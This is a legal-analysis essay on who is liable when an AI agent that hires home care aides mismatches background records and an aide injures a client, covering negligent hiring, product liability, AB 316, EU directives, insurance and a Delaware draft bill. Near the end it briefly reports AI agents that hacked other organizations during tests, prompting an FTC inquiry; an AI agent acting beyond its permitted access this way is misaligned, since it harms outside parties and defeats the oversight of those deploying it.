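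A company's role in a transaction can change the result. internetcases' *Section 230 did not protect online car sharing platform* describes a ruling against Turo, which helps people rent out their cars. The court let a city's claims proceed because they concerned Turo's part in arranging rentals rather than what its users wrote in their listings. McPeak's *Platform Immunity Redefined* would apply this sort of distinction generally by tying immunity to the economic relationship between a platform and its users. A marketplace that earned money from each care placement would then presumably have less protection than a message board.

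The decision closest to the care case is *Martin v. Care.com, Inc.* (2025), from the Appellate Court of Illinois. In April 2022 the parents of a newborn hired a nanny whose Care.com profile displayed a background check badge. They allege that within days she squeezed or shook the baby hard enough to break eight of his ribs, which she denies. Police arrested the father. Prosecutors moved to drop the case against him in 2023, after learning that the nanny had a history of child abuse allegations in another state.

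The background check had found no criminal record. Care.com's standards excluded anyone ever accused of child abuse, but an executive testified that the company did not ask caregivers about such accusations. The appellate court allowed the parents to sue for consumer fraud and negligent misrepresentation because both claims depended on what Care.com had said about its screening. Care.com pointed to disclaimers in its 26-page terms of use, but the judges found that the terms never mentioned "CareCheck", the name of the check. The order is not binding precedent, and no court has yet decided whether Care.com misled the parents or whether the allegations against the nanny were true.

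An earlier case shows how much a company's own promises matter. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Care.com's investors because the company had not said it would vet every caregiver (O'Brien, 2020, *Care.com Escapes Investors' Background Check Suit*). Once Care.com told families that it checked everyone, they had grounds to sue. Similarly, Angi, a contractor marketplace, failed to get a lawsuit dismissed after it allegedly promoted a contractor without verifying his license (Goldman, 2024, *Angi Can't Dismiss Lawsuit Over Failed Vendor Authentication*). Rosie, a Seattle start-up, takes on the same risk by selling memberships for booking "vetted caregivers" (Bishop, 2026, *From dishes to diapers*).

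This gives marketplaces a reason to avoid checking caregivers or making promises about them. The judges in *Martin* acknowledged that if Care.com had left all checks to families, publisher liability might have been the only basis for a negligence claim. Illinois law partly prevents marketplaces from taking this approach. Under the statute in FindLaw's *Unlawful practices for Internet dating services, Internet child care services*, an online home care service breaks the law if it gives no notice about criminal screening or falsely indicates that it has done any.

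Section 230 does not protect an agency from liability for its hiring. The *Martin* court cited an earlier Illinois ruling that an employer's duty to supervise its staff is separate from anything a publisher does, and the duty to choose them carefully is separate for the same reason. A marketplace may weaken its Section 230 protection by using an AI agent. If the agent interviews a caregiver and writes that she is "excellent with dementia patients", the marketplace has arguably written that sentence itself.

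### Negligent hiring in the care case

An employer is liable for negligent hiring if it hired someone it knew or should have known was unfit for the job, and that unfitness caused the injury. The wording varies by state. "Should have known" covers whatever reasonable care would have revealed, so the company can't defend itself by showing that no employee had read the aide's file.

Courts expect employers to investigate applicants more thoroughly when a job gives access to vulnerable people or private homes. In 1983 Minnesota's highest court upheld a verdict against the operators of an apartment building who had given a passkey to a manager with a violent criminal record. He used the key to enter a tenant's apartment and rape her. In 1998 a Massachusetts jury awarded $26.5 million after a home care aide murdered a client with quadriplegia and the client's grandmother. The aide's employer had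 not checked his record, which included larceny convictions. A company that sends an aide to a person with dementia can expect courts to hold it to a similarly demanding standard.

The aide's record of abuse makes her unfit, so the main dispute would be what a reasonable check would have shown. If a court had convicted her, a criminal check on the right person would probably have found the conviction. If a state agency had made a finding of abuse without a prosecution, the company would have needed to search the abuse registry. If a nursing home had dismissed her quietly, only a conversation with that employer would have revealed the reason.

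Suppose her application gave her full name, date of birth, Social Security number and past addresses. The background report gave a different date of birth and an address in a county where she had never lived. The agent compared only the first and last names, found that they matched, and recorded a clean result.

Checking the date of birth as well as the name would almost certainly have exposed the error. Suppose 500 American women share the aide's name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,260 days. The chance that any of the other 499 shares her date of birth is about 499 ÷ 18,260, or 2.7%. The company already had both dates, and software can compare them at almost no cost, so the company would have difficulty arguing that it was reasonable to skip the check.

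The company would have a much better defense if the reporting firm had made the mistake. Suppose the agent ordered the report with the correct details, and the firm attached the other woman's history to the aide's name, date of birth and address. The report would look correct, and a careful human manager would have accepted it too. The client could still argue that the company should have searched the abuse registry or spoken to a former employer.

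In Florida, if an employee deliberately injures someone, the law presumes that the employer was not negligent in hiring him as long as its background investigation found nothing worrying. The investigation must include a state criminal records check, an application form with questions about convictions, an interview, and a reasonable effort to contact references and former employers. The statute does not explicitly require a human to hold the interview, and two unanswered calls might count as a reasonable effort. But the presumption would not protect this company, because the investigation must cover the person hired and the company investigated someone else.

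To prove causation, the client must show that a proper check would have kept the aide out of her home and that the aide's unfitness led to the injury. Every model in Andon Labs' replays recommended an applicant with several warning signs, but arguing that its agent would have hired the aide anyway would not help the company. The question is what would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. In Texas, a registry listing would have made the hire illegal.

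The second part depends on how the injury happened. If an aide with a finding against her for striking a nursing home resident grabs a client in anger and breaks the client's wrist, the connection is clear. If the client slips on a wet floor while the aide is helping her correctly, the aide's record has nothing to do with the injury. If the client falls because nobody taught the aide to use a hoist, the better claim is for negligent training. A case against a marketplace can also fail on causation. *Letgo Escapes Suit Over Couple Killed By Fake Car Seller* (Curley, 2022) reports that a Colorado judge found the website Letgo unprotected by Section 230 but still dismissed the claims, because the complaint did not adequately allege that Letgo's conduct had caused the deaths.

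### Errors against the worker

A company worried by the care case might tell its agent to reject anyone whose name appears in a criminal database or abuse registry. In the example above, a single entry for the aide would cause the agent to reject 499 other women with the same name. Comparing dates of birth as well would protect both the clients and almost all of these women.

The dispute process in the Fair Credit Reporting Act may not help a rejected applicant if the agent searched a public registry itself and mistook her for another woman listed there. The entry is accurate for that woman, so the registry has nothing to correct. Only the agency can fix the mistake, and an applicant who receives an automatic rejection may not know that a mistake was made.

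Correcting an error in a background report may not restore a caregiver's account. Care.com's terms, as the Appellate Court of Illinois quoted them, allow the company to close a caregiver's account because of a background report, with no obligation to reinstate her if the information later changes. This lets the company avoid the risk of readmitting a dangerous person, but a caregiver can lose access to her clients because of somebody else's record.

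Workers also face danger in the homes they enter. Courthouse News reported a lawsuit by a babysitter who alleged that the husband in a family she found through Care.com exposed himself to her while she was caring for the baby. She said he was a convicted sex offender and that nobody had checked the household's members. Care.com asked the court to dismiss the case under the Communications Decency Act. An agency that employs its aides is more directly responsible for their safety at work, so its AI agent needs information about the people in the client's home as well as about the aide.

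## Who is liable when the agent's choice injures someone

In the care case, the client can claim that the company was negligent in hiring the aide. She could also sue the aide, the firm that configured the agent, the agent's developers and the supplier of the background check, but she cannot sue the agent itself.

Most of her claims depend on why the agent accepted a report about another woman. Perhaps nobody had instructed the agent to compare dates of birth. Perhaps it had that instruction and had followed it in thousands of hires, but failed to do so once, as language models sometimes do. Or perhaps the supplier had filed the other woman's clean history under the aide's name and date of birth, so the report showed no mismatch.

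### The aide

If the aide grabs the client in anger and breaks her wrist, the client can sue for battery and has to prove that the aide meant to grab her and that the grab caused the injury. If the aide drops her during a lift, the client can sue for negligence and has to show that a reasonably careful aide would have lifted her differently. The AI agent is irrelevant to both claims. Either claim can fail for lack of proof because the only witness has dementia, but an X-ray or a pattern of bruises may be enough.

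The aide's employer can also be vicariously liable for her wrong. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. Lifting clients is part of an aide's work, so the company would have to pay for an injury caused by a careless lift, however its agent had chosen her.

Courts disagree about when employers are liable for an employee's deliberate violence. In 1995 California's highest court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a technician who had sexually assaulted a patient after an ultrasound, because his reasons had nothing to do with his work. Six years later, Britain's highest court held the operator of a boarding house for schoolboys liable for abuse by its warden, because the abuse was so closely connected with his job of looking after the boys. Where courts follow the California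 approach, a client whose aide attacked her has to show that the company itself was careless in hiring, which makes the agent's conduct central to the case.

### The company that deployed the agent

Suppose a human recruiter had handled the aide's application and carelessly overlooked the different dates of birth. The company would be liable because she was doing her job when she made the mistake. The client would not have to prove any fault in the company's training or procedures.

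The same reasoning does not work for an AI agent. Vicarious liability normally requires a wrongdoer who was careless or meant harm. Software owes no legal duties, so it cannot be careless in the legal sense, and it has no legally recognized intentions. The client therefore has to show that people at the company were careless, such as in choosing the agent, configuring it, testing it or leaving it unsupervised.

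Proving that the company failed to take reasonable care is easy if there was no check on dates of birth, since comparing them would have taken almost no effort. It is much harder if the agent was told to compare them and made one mistake. The company can argue that it bought a well-tested product, gave it the right instructions and reviewed samples of its work. If a court accepts that this was reasonable care, the client loses a claim she would have won if a human had made the same mistake.

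Under the rule that software is its user's tool, an email the agent sends counts as the company's email, which is enough to make a contract. An injury claim also requires that the company's act was careless, and the rule does not establish that.

The client has two good replies. An employer itself owes the duty to choose its workers carefully, so a judge could ask whether anyone had properly investigated this aide, rather than whether the company had chosen its software sensibly. On that approach, the mistake itself would breach the duty. She could also rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence when the defendant controlled the cause of an accident that does not usually happen without negligence. Hiring one woman on another's record looks like such an accident. It is uncertain whether courts will accept either argument when an AI agent made the mistake.

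Who is liable will affect how much companies gain by replacing recruiters with agents. Suppose human recruiters carelessly mix up two people once in every 2,000 hires, and an agent makes the same mistake once in every 10,000. Over 10,000 hires, a company with recruiters would be liable for five mix-ups. A company with an agent and sensible procedures would have one, and might not be liable for it. If the law did hold the company liable, switching to the agent would still cut the mix-ups it was liable for by four-fifths, so the rule would hardly discourage the use of safer software.

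### The firms that configured and developed the agent

A care company may pay another firm to set up its agent. If that firm set the agent to match applicants to records by name alone, the client can sue the firm for negligence. A firm that works for one customer can owe a duty of care to outsiders when it should realize that its work protects them from physical harm, and checking the records of home care aides clearly does. The client must prove that the firm chose the setting, that a competent firm would have chosen differently, and that a better setting would have kept the aide out of her home. Her claim may fail on the first point if the care company asked for a looser match or changed the setting later.

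The standard for competent work is also likely to rise. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warn that precautions a court would accept now could seem negligent once the industry adopts firmer standards (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

The developer of the agent product could be liable under a different theory, product liability. In most American states, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes. To prove that the design was defective, an injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, or that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The obvious alternative here is an agent that cannot send an offer when the dates of birth differ. The client could also argue that the developer failed to warn customers that the agent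 sometimes skips instructions.

Her first obstacle is that software may not count as a product. Mukherjee and Chang note that courts have often refused to treat it as one, reasoning that it supplies only information and recommendations. In 2025, however, a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, distinguishing the chatbot's design from what it expressed. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that this ruling will help much with purely functional agents, because the case concerned humanlike features. But it seems at least as likely that the ruling will help, because an agent that matches records and sends offers does a mechanical job, and its failures look more like those of a faulty machine than like bad advice in a book.

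Another person's crime can break the chain of causation, so the developer will also argue that the aide, not the software, broke the client's wrist. That argument usually fails when the missing precaution exists to prevent that kind of crime, and background checks exist to keep violent people away from clients.

The company that made the underlying AI model is harder to hold liable. American courts would probably treat it like a parts supplier, which is liable if the part is defective or if the supplier had a substantial role in designing the finished product. A general-purpose model is probably not defective just because it occasionally skips an instruction, since businesses that build on such models know this happens.

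### The supplier of the background check

A supplier that matches people by name alone can breach its duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to follow reasonable procedures. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, once compared only first and last names when it marked consumers as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to one man because of the alert, and he led a class action in which a jury found that TransUnion had broken the Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court reduced the class, holding that most of its members had suffered no concrete harm. The Act gives the right to sue to the person the report is about, so the client would have to sue under ordinary negligence law instead.

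Many states accept a rule that fits her case. Someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to people whom the error foreseeably endangers, even if those people never saw the information. In 1997 California's highest court applied this rule to school districts that had warmly recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. A student at his next school said he had molested her. A supplier that sells checks on home care aides knows that a false report would endanger the people those aides care for.

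The client must prove that the report was false, that the supplier was careless, and that the care company relied on the report. She has a strong case if the supplier filed the wrong history under the aide's name. If the agent ordered a report by name alone and received an accurate report on the other woman, the claim probably fails because the supplier gave no false information. The supplier may have disclaimed accuracy in its contract with the care company, but the client never agreed to that contract.

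### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The agent's one-off slip resembles the case Andreas Matthias described in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what those machines will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is justly responsible for some of the harm they do.

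This argument is weaker than it seems in the care case. People at the company could predict that the agent would skip the comparison for some aides, even if they couldn't predict that it would do so for this one. Negligence law's foreseeability requirement generally applies only to the type of harm. Also, Matthias was concerned with moral responsibility, while vicarious liability already makes employers pay for harm they are not to blame for.

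Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law and economics. Businesses traditionally control human agents with incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and who act too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise. He is probably right that a care company can't discipline software as it would a recruiter. But this strengthens an injured client's case against the company, because a business that can't watch every decision has more reason to install a block that the agent can't skip.

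Mukherjee and Chang argue more broadly that an agent's autonomy obscures both what was foreseeable and what counts as reasonable care, so companies can profit from systems that shield them from liability. One of their examples is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged the car's safety driver instead. That shows a gap in criminal law, which usually requires a guilty mind, but Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks. In another example, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a trapped pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Cruise reportedly paid her at least $8 million, so the lack of a human driver did not prevent compensation. These cases do not show that every victim would be paid, because large companies with reputations to protect have strong reasons to settle.

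Ordinary negligence law covers many of an agent's one-off mistakes, more than its critics allow, because adding a check to software is cheap. American courts sometimes apply a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose the agent confuses two people once in 10,000 hires, one such mix-up in ten leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $400,000. The expected loss is $400,000 ÷ 100,000, or $4 per hire. A fixed rule that blocks any offer when the dates of birth differ would cost a few cents per hire, so leaving it out would be negligent. A human review costing $15 per hire would not be required on these figures, so negligence law would not cover mistakes that only such an expensive safeguard would have caught.

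Mukherjee and Chang's solution, Operational Agency, would help courts find human fault by examining how the system worked. It uses the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal graph connects these features to the developers, deployers and users who shaped them. In the care case, a court would ask whether the agent had been instructed to fill the vacancy quickly, whether it had registered the different dates, and whether anything could have stopped the offer. These questions are sensible and don't require the court to treat software as a person. But if the court finds that the people involved were careful and the safeguards were good, the client still has nobody to hold liable.

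Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, address that problem more directly in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They propose to judge an AI system's behavior by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and to hold the people and organizations that use it responsible for meeting them, so that a business cannot lower its duty of care by replacing a human with software. A careful recruiter would have compared the dates of birth, so the company would be liable when its agent did not. The proposal is harder to apply to tasks that no human has done, because they have no familiar standard of care.

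Strict liability would make the company pay without proof that it was careless. It has a precedent in animal law, which inspired the comparison with dogs that Weinstock and his colleagues draw. In many places, the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous is liable however carefully she kept it. Supporters can argue that the company decides how many aides to place, profits from each one and can spread the cost of injuries across its clients, while an injured client can't inspect the software. The main objection is that the company would also pay for injuries that no sensible precaution could have prevented, and might raise its prices or refuse difficult clients. A legislature would also have to define which injuries an AI agent has caused, which is not obvious when the agent correctly read a false report.

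The approaches give different answers on whether the care company is liable for hiring the aide:

| Approach | A check was missing | The agent slipped once | The supplier made the mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | If a reasonable safeguard would have caught the slip | Probably not |
| Operational Agency | Yes | If the evidence points to poor safeguards | Probably not |
| Ayres and Balkin | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
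| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the law defines harm caused by AI |

Ayres and Balkin's approach seems the best fit. It leaves the client no worse off than if a human recruiter had made the mistake, and it doesn't make the company pay for an error a careful recruiter would also have missed.

### What California's AB 316 settles

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule as Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026. The rule covers the care company, the firm that configured its agent and the developers.

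Under an old rule, an independent event can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and an injury. Lawmakers worried that a company could present its AI system's decision as such an event. The California Legislature's official analysis of the bill, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), acknowledges that nobody had tested this defense in court and calls the bill "largely preemptive".

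The bill's final text expressly lets defendants use any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. The client still has to prove negligence or a defective product. The text therefore does not support the objection by TechNet, a technology industry group, that the bill would create strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability and user error.

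A company cannot defend itself by blaming its agent for acting alone, but it may well have a defense if it says it took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the error. In the hardest case, a company could make either argument about the same error, and courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability is only the forbidden defense in different words.

Evidence that other people were at fault can also reduce what the company pays. Suppose a jury values the client's injury at $400,000, with $100,000 for financial losses and $300,000 for pain and suffering. It assigns 60% of the fault to the aide and 40% to the company for negligent hiring. In California, the company can be liable for all the financial losses but only for its own share of the rest. It would owe $220,000 ($100,000 plus 40% of $300,000), and the client could seek the remaining $180,000 only from the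 aide. If the company were vicariously liable for the aide's act, it would owe the full $400,000.

### The European directives

The EU has gone further than California on defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and defines software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date, while older products stay under rules from 1985.

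An agent released in 2025 could still come under the new rules if a later update substantially modifies it. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text before signature, treat such an update as a new release. They also confirm that AI systems are products, whether they run on a customer's computer or in the cloud.

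"Manufacturer" includes a business that puts its own brand on another company's agent, and one that builds an agent for its own use, as Cera did in Britain. It also includes a firm that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Ordinary configuration would probably not count as substantial modification, but giving a general office agent the power to hire care workers might. The developer of the underlying model can be liable as the maker of a component, unless it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions.

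The client would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its ability to keep learning and, if it is meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent that harm. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this causes. A developer would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that the agent's error was a one-off.

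The directive also makes the client's claim easier to prove. Once she has presented enough evidence to make it plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. A missing log counts as breaking such a rule if the law required the agent to keep one, but the AI Act's logging duties for hiring agents do not start until December 2027.

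Even after full disclosure, the client may be unable to explain why the agent skipped a comparison. She does not have to explain how the AI works. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused her injury, and the court must then presume what she has shown to be likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

The developer also cannot reduce its liability to the client by pointing to the aide's violence or to a contract clause. It can escape liability by proving that, while the developer controlled the product, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defense in some circumstances. The defense would be hard to prove for a failure as well known as a skipped instruction.

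Her claim could still fail because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the old rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The supplier of a false background report would make this argument and probably succeed. The developer could also try it by describing the agent's "clean" result as information, but an agent that also sends the offer does more than provide information.

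The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money. A rejected applicant could not use the directive to claim lost wages or compensation for discrimination.

The directive's greatest limitation for the client is that it does not cover services as such. A care company that buys an agent and uses it normally is a service provider, so the client would have to prove the company's fault under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with that claim. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, the directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and created a rebuttable presumption of causation.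 The presumption would have linked the company's fault to what the AI did, but the client would still have had to prove the fault.

The European Commission proposed that directive in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and it gives an injured person no general right to compensation.

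### Lawsuits instead of new rules in Washington

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event on September 25. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also criticized humanlike descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. His tool comparison works well for an agent that follows its instructions,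 but less well for one that is told to compare dates of birth and doesn't.

Days later, a senior FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that has investigated incidents for both companies. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The inquiry followed incidents in which agents hacked other organizations during tests. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so the inquiry may change how developers behave, but it would not decide an injured client's claim for damages.

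Some experts doubt that existing law covers such agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the main federal hacking law requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, fears an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". These doubts are well founded for crimes that require intent, but they matter much less in the care case, because the client can win by proving carelessness or a defective product.

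The bills before Congress also focus on hacking. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would not help the client. It would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act could help the client more. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The client would then have a better claim against the developer than against the care company that chose to let its agent hire without review.

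*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could displace AB 316, but it would be less likely to affect the ordinary state negligence law on which most of the client's claims depend.

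## Whether anyone can pay: limited liability, contracts and insurance

Suppose the client in the care case wins $2 million from the company because her broken wrist became infected and she now needs nursing day and night. The company has $250,000 and a liability policy that pays up to $1 million. If the insurer pays the full $1 million, she collects $1.25 million and the other $750,000 goes unpaid. If the insurer denies the claim, she collects $250,000, an eighth of the award.

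The company's owners normally owe her nothing more. Limited liability means that the owners of a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC) can lose the money they put into it, but its creditors can't take their houses or savings. Courts make an exception, known as piercing the veil, when owners have treated the company as a sham or mixed its money with their own. They rarely do so only because the owners put too little money into the company. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a New York taxi sued a shareholder of ten taxi corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone was not a reason to make the shareholder pay.

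A home care business could copy the taxi owner by setting up a separate company for each of its offices. Running many small companies used to take a lot of staff time, but an AI agent could do the paperwork for fifty of them about as easily as for one.

### Contracts with the developer

The company's contract with the firm that sold it the agent will probably prevent it from recovering its losses from that firm. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post on a blog about the liability of directors and officers, warns that buying an AI tool can look like taking out an ordinary software subscription. According to the post, liability for getting the legal relationship wrong "does not flow to the vendor; it flows to the company", and under Delaware law to the directors and officers who should have been overseeing it.

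Developers protect themselves partly with a liability cap, which limits what a customer can recover. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms have set the cap, with some exceptions, at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, which cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts, set it at the greater of that amount and $100. If the care company pays $2,000 a month for its agent under a 12-month cap, it can recover at most $24,000, less than 2% of the $1.25 million that it and its insurer have paid. The cap also limits the insurer, because an insurer that sues to get its money back has only the rights of the company it insured.

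Developers also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Under the same OpenAI terms of use, a business must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims "arising out of or relating to your use of the Services". Developers indemnify their business customers too, but mainly against copyright claims, and a copyright indemnity does not cover an injury such as a broken wrist.

Neither clause binds the client, who never signed the contract. She can sue the developer for the full $2 million if she proves negligence or a defective product. The developer could then demand the money from the care company, but an indemnity from a company with $250,000 is worth little unless the company's insurance covers it. Many courts also refuse to enforce such clauses when the party they protect was reckless or meant harm. The indemnity could still hurt other injured clients, since the developer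 would compete with them for the company's remaining assets.

### Insurance for an agent's mistakes

A home care company usually has general liability insurance, which covers injuries to outsiders, and professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in its services. California requires licensed home care agencies to carry at least $1 million in coverage per incident. Until recently, most of these policies did not mention AI, so an insurer had no obvious reason to treat an AI agent's mistake differently from a clerk's.

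In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 leaves the cover for bodily injury in place, so a company with that form would still be insured for the broken wrist. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for professional and management policies, which removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

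Under the broad Verisk form, the insurer would argue that the client's injury arose out of generative AI because an AI agent chose the aide. The company would reply that the injury arose out of the aide's temper. Many courts require only some causal connection for one thing to "arise out of" another, though they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. To win her claim for negligent hiring, the client has to show that the agent's mistake put the aide in her home, and the insurer can use the same evidence to refuse payment. If the aide had instead dropped her during a lift, she could make her claim without mentioning the agent, and the exclusion would be much harder to apply.

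An older exclusion, form CG 21 46 from 1998, may be a bigger obstacle. It excludes injuries from the abuse of anyone "in the care, custody or control of any insured", as well as negligence in hiring, investigating or supervising the abuser. A care company with this form in its policy would have no cover for a deliberate attack by an aide, whether a person or an AI agent had hired the aide, unless it had bought separate abuse cover, which often has a lower limit.

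A few firms now sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in San Francisco, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them. These firms have a reason to test agents carefully, which a small care company may not know how to do. But a policy that pays only when performance gets worse might not cover a rare error that the agent already made at the same rate when the insurer tested it, such as confusing two people once in 10,000 hires.

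### Delaware's draft bill

A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would allow an AI agent to run an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The draft is dated June 2, and no legislator has introduced it yet. Other states watch Delaware's company law closely because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home there. The idea came from a subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission. According to the Commission (2025), the subcommittee was working on a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary program for testing something under relaxed rules.

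Each AIC has a single owner, called its member, which can be a person or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The member supplies the money and designates an AI agent as manager. Under the draft's definition, the agent runs the business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC can sue and be sued, and can do anything lawful except banking. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has to run the business and, within 30 days, designate a new agent.

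AICs could operate only inside the sandbox, which would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24 months. A committee with ten voting members, chaired by Delaware's secretary of state, would choose the participants. Applicants would list the state rules they want waived, and the committee could grant exemptions, but the agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. For example, the department responsible for the state's background checks on care workers could refuse to let an applicant skip them. If no agency enforces a rule, such as one enforced only through private lawsuits, no agency could veto an exemption from it. State criminal and consumer protection law would always apply, and Delaware has no power to waive federal law. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision on an application.

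The manager must document its every action in a signed record, which can be electronic. Participants must keep their records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. That may be too short, because the draft allows some claims to be brought for three years after a dissolved AIC publishes a notice.

Section 81-103 would help an injured person by presuming that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent possesses, retains or can derive. If the application and the background report gave different dates of birth, the AIC would be presumed to know that they differed, even if the agent never compared them. A court would then find it much easier to call the hire careless.

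The same section presumes that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. This could work against the client, because the standard general liability policy excludes injuries "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". An insurer could argue that the policy doesn't cover an injury that Delaware law presumes the agent intended. The company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the agent had only been trying to fill a vacancy, but the draft would be safer if it limited the presumption to questions of liability.

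Directors' and officers' insurance has a more basic difficulty with AICs because it normally protects the people who manage a company, and an AIC's manager is not a person. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC "an entirely new challenge" for that industry. The draft allows an AIC to insure its member but doesn't require the AIC to have any insurance.

### The shield and the duty to add capital

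The care company could not run its present service as an AIC, because an AIC may test its service only with other entities, a term that excludes individuals. It could not sell care directly to an 82-year-old woman, but it could apparently sell it to her family trust, and it could work for a home care agency. Suppose an AIC chooses aides for an agency and has the same $250,000, all in cash, the same $1 million policy, and no debts. Its agent mixes up the two women, and the client wins her $2 million claim against the AIC. Suppose also that the agency, which she could otherwise sue, has gone out of business.

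The AIC would have had to tell the agency about the liability shield before they did business, but it had no such duty to the client, who was not its customer and never had a chance to refuse.

Under Section 81-303, as is usual for LLCs, the member does not owe the company's debts merely because it is the member, however little capital the AIC has. The section also protects the member from being held liable solely because the AIC was its instrumentality or agent, but only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act. This second protection blocks the argument that the AIC is only a tool and its user should answer for it.

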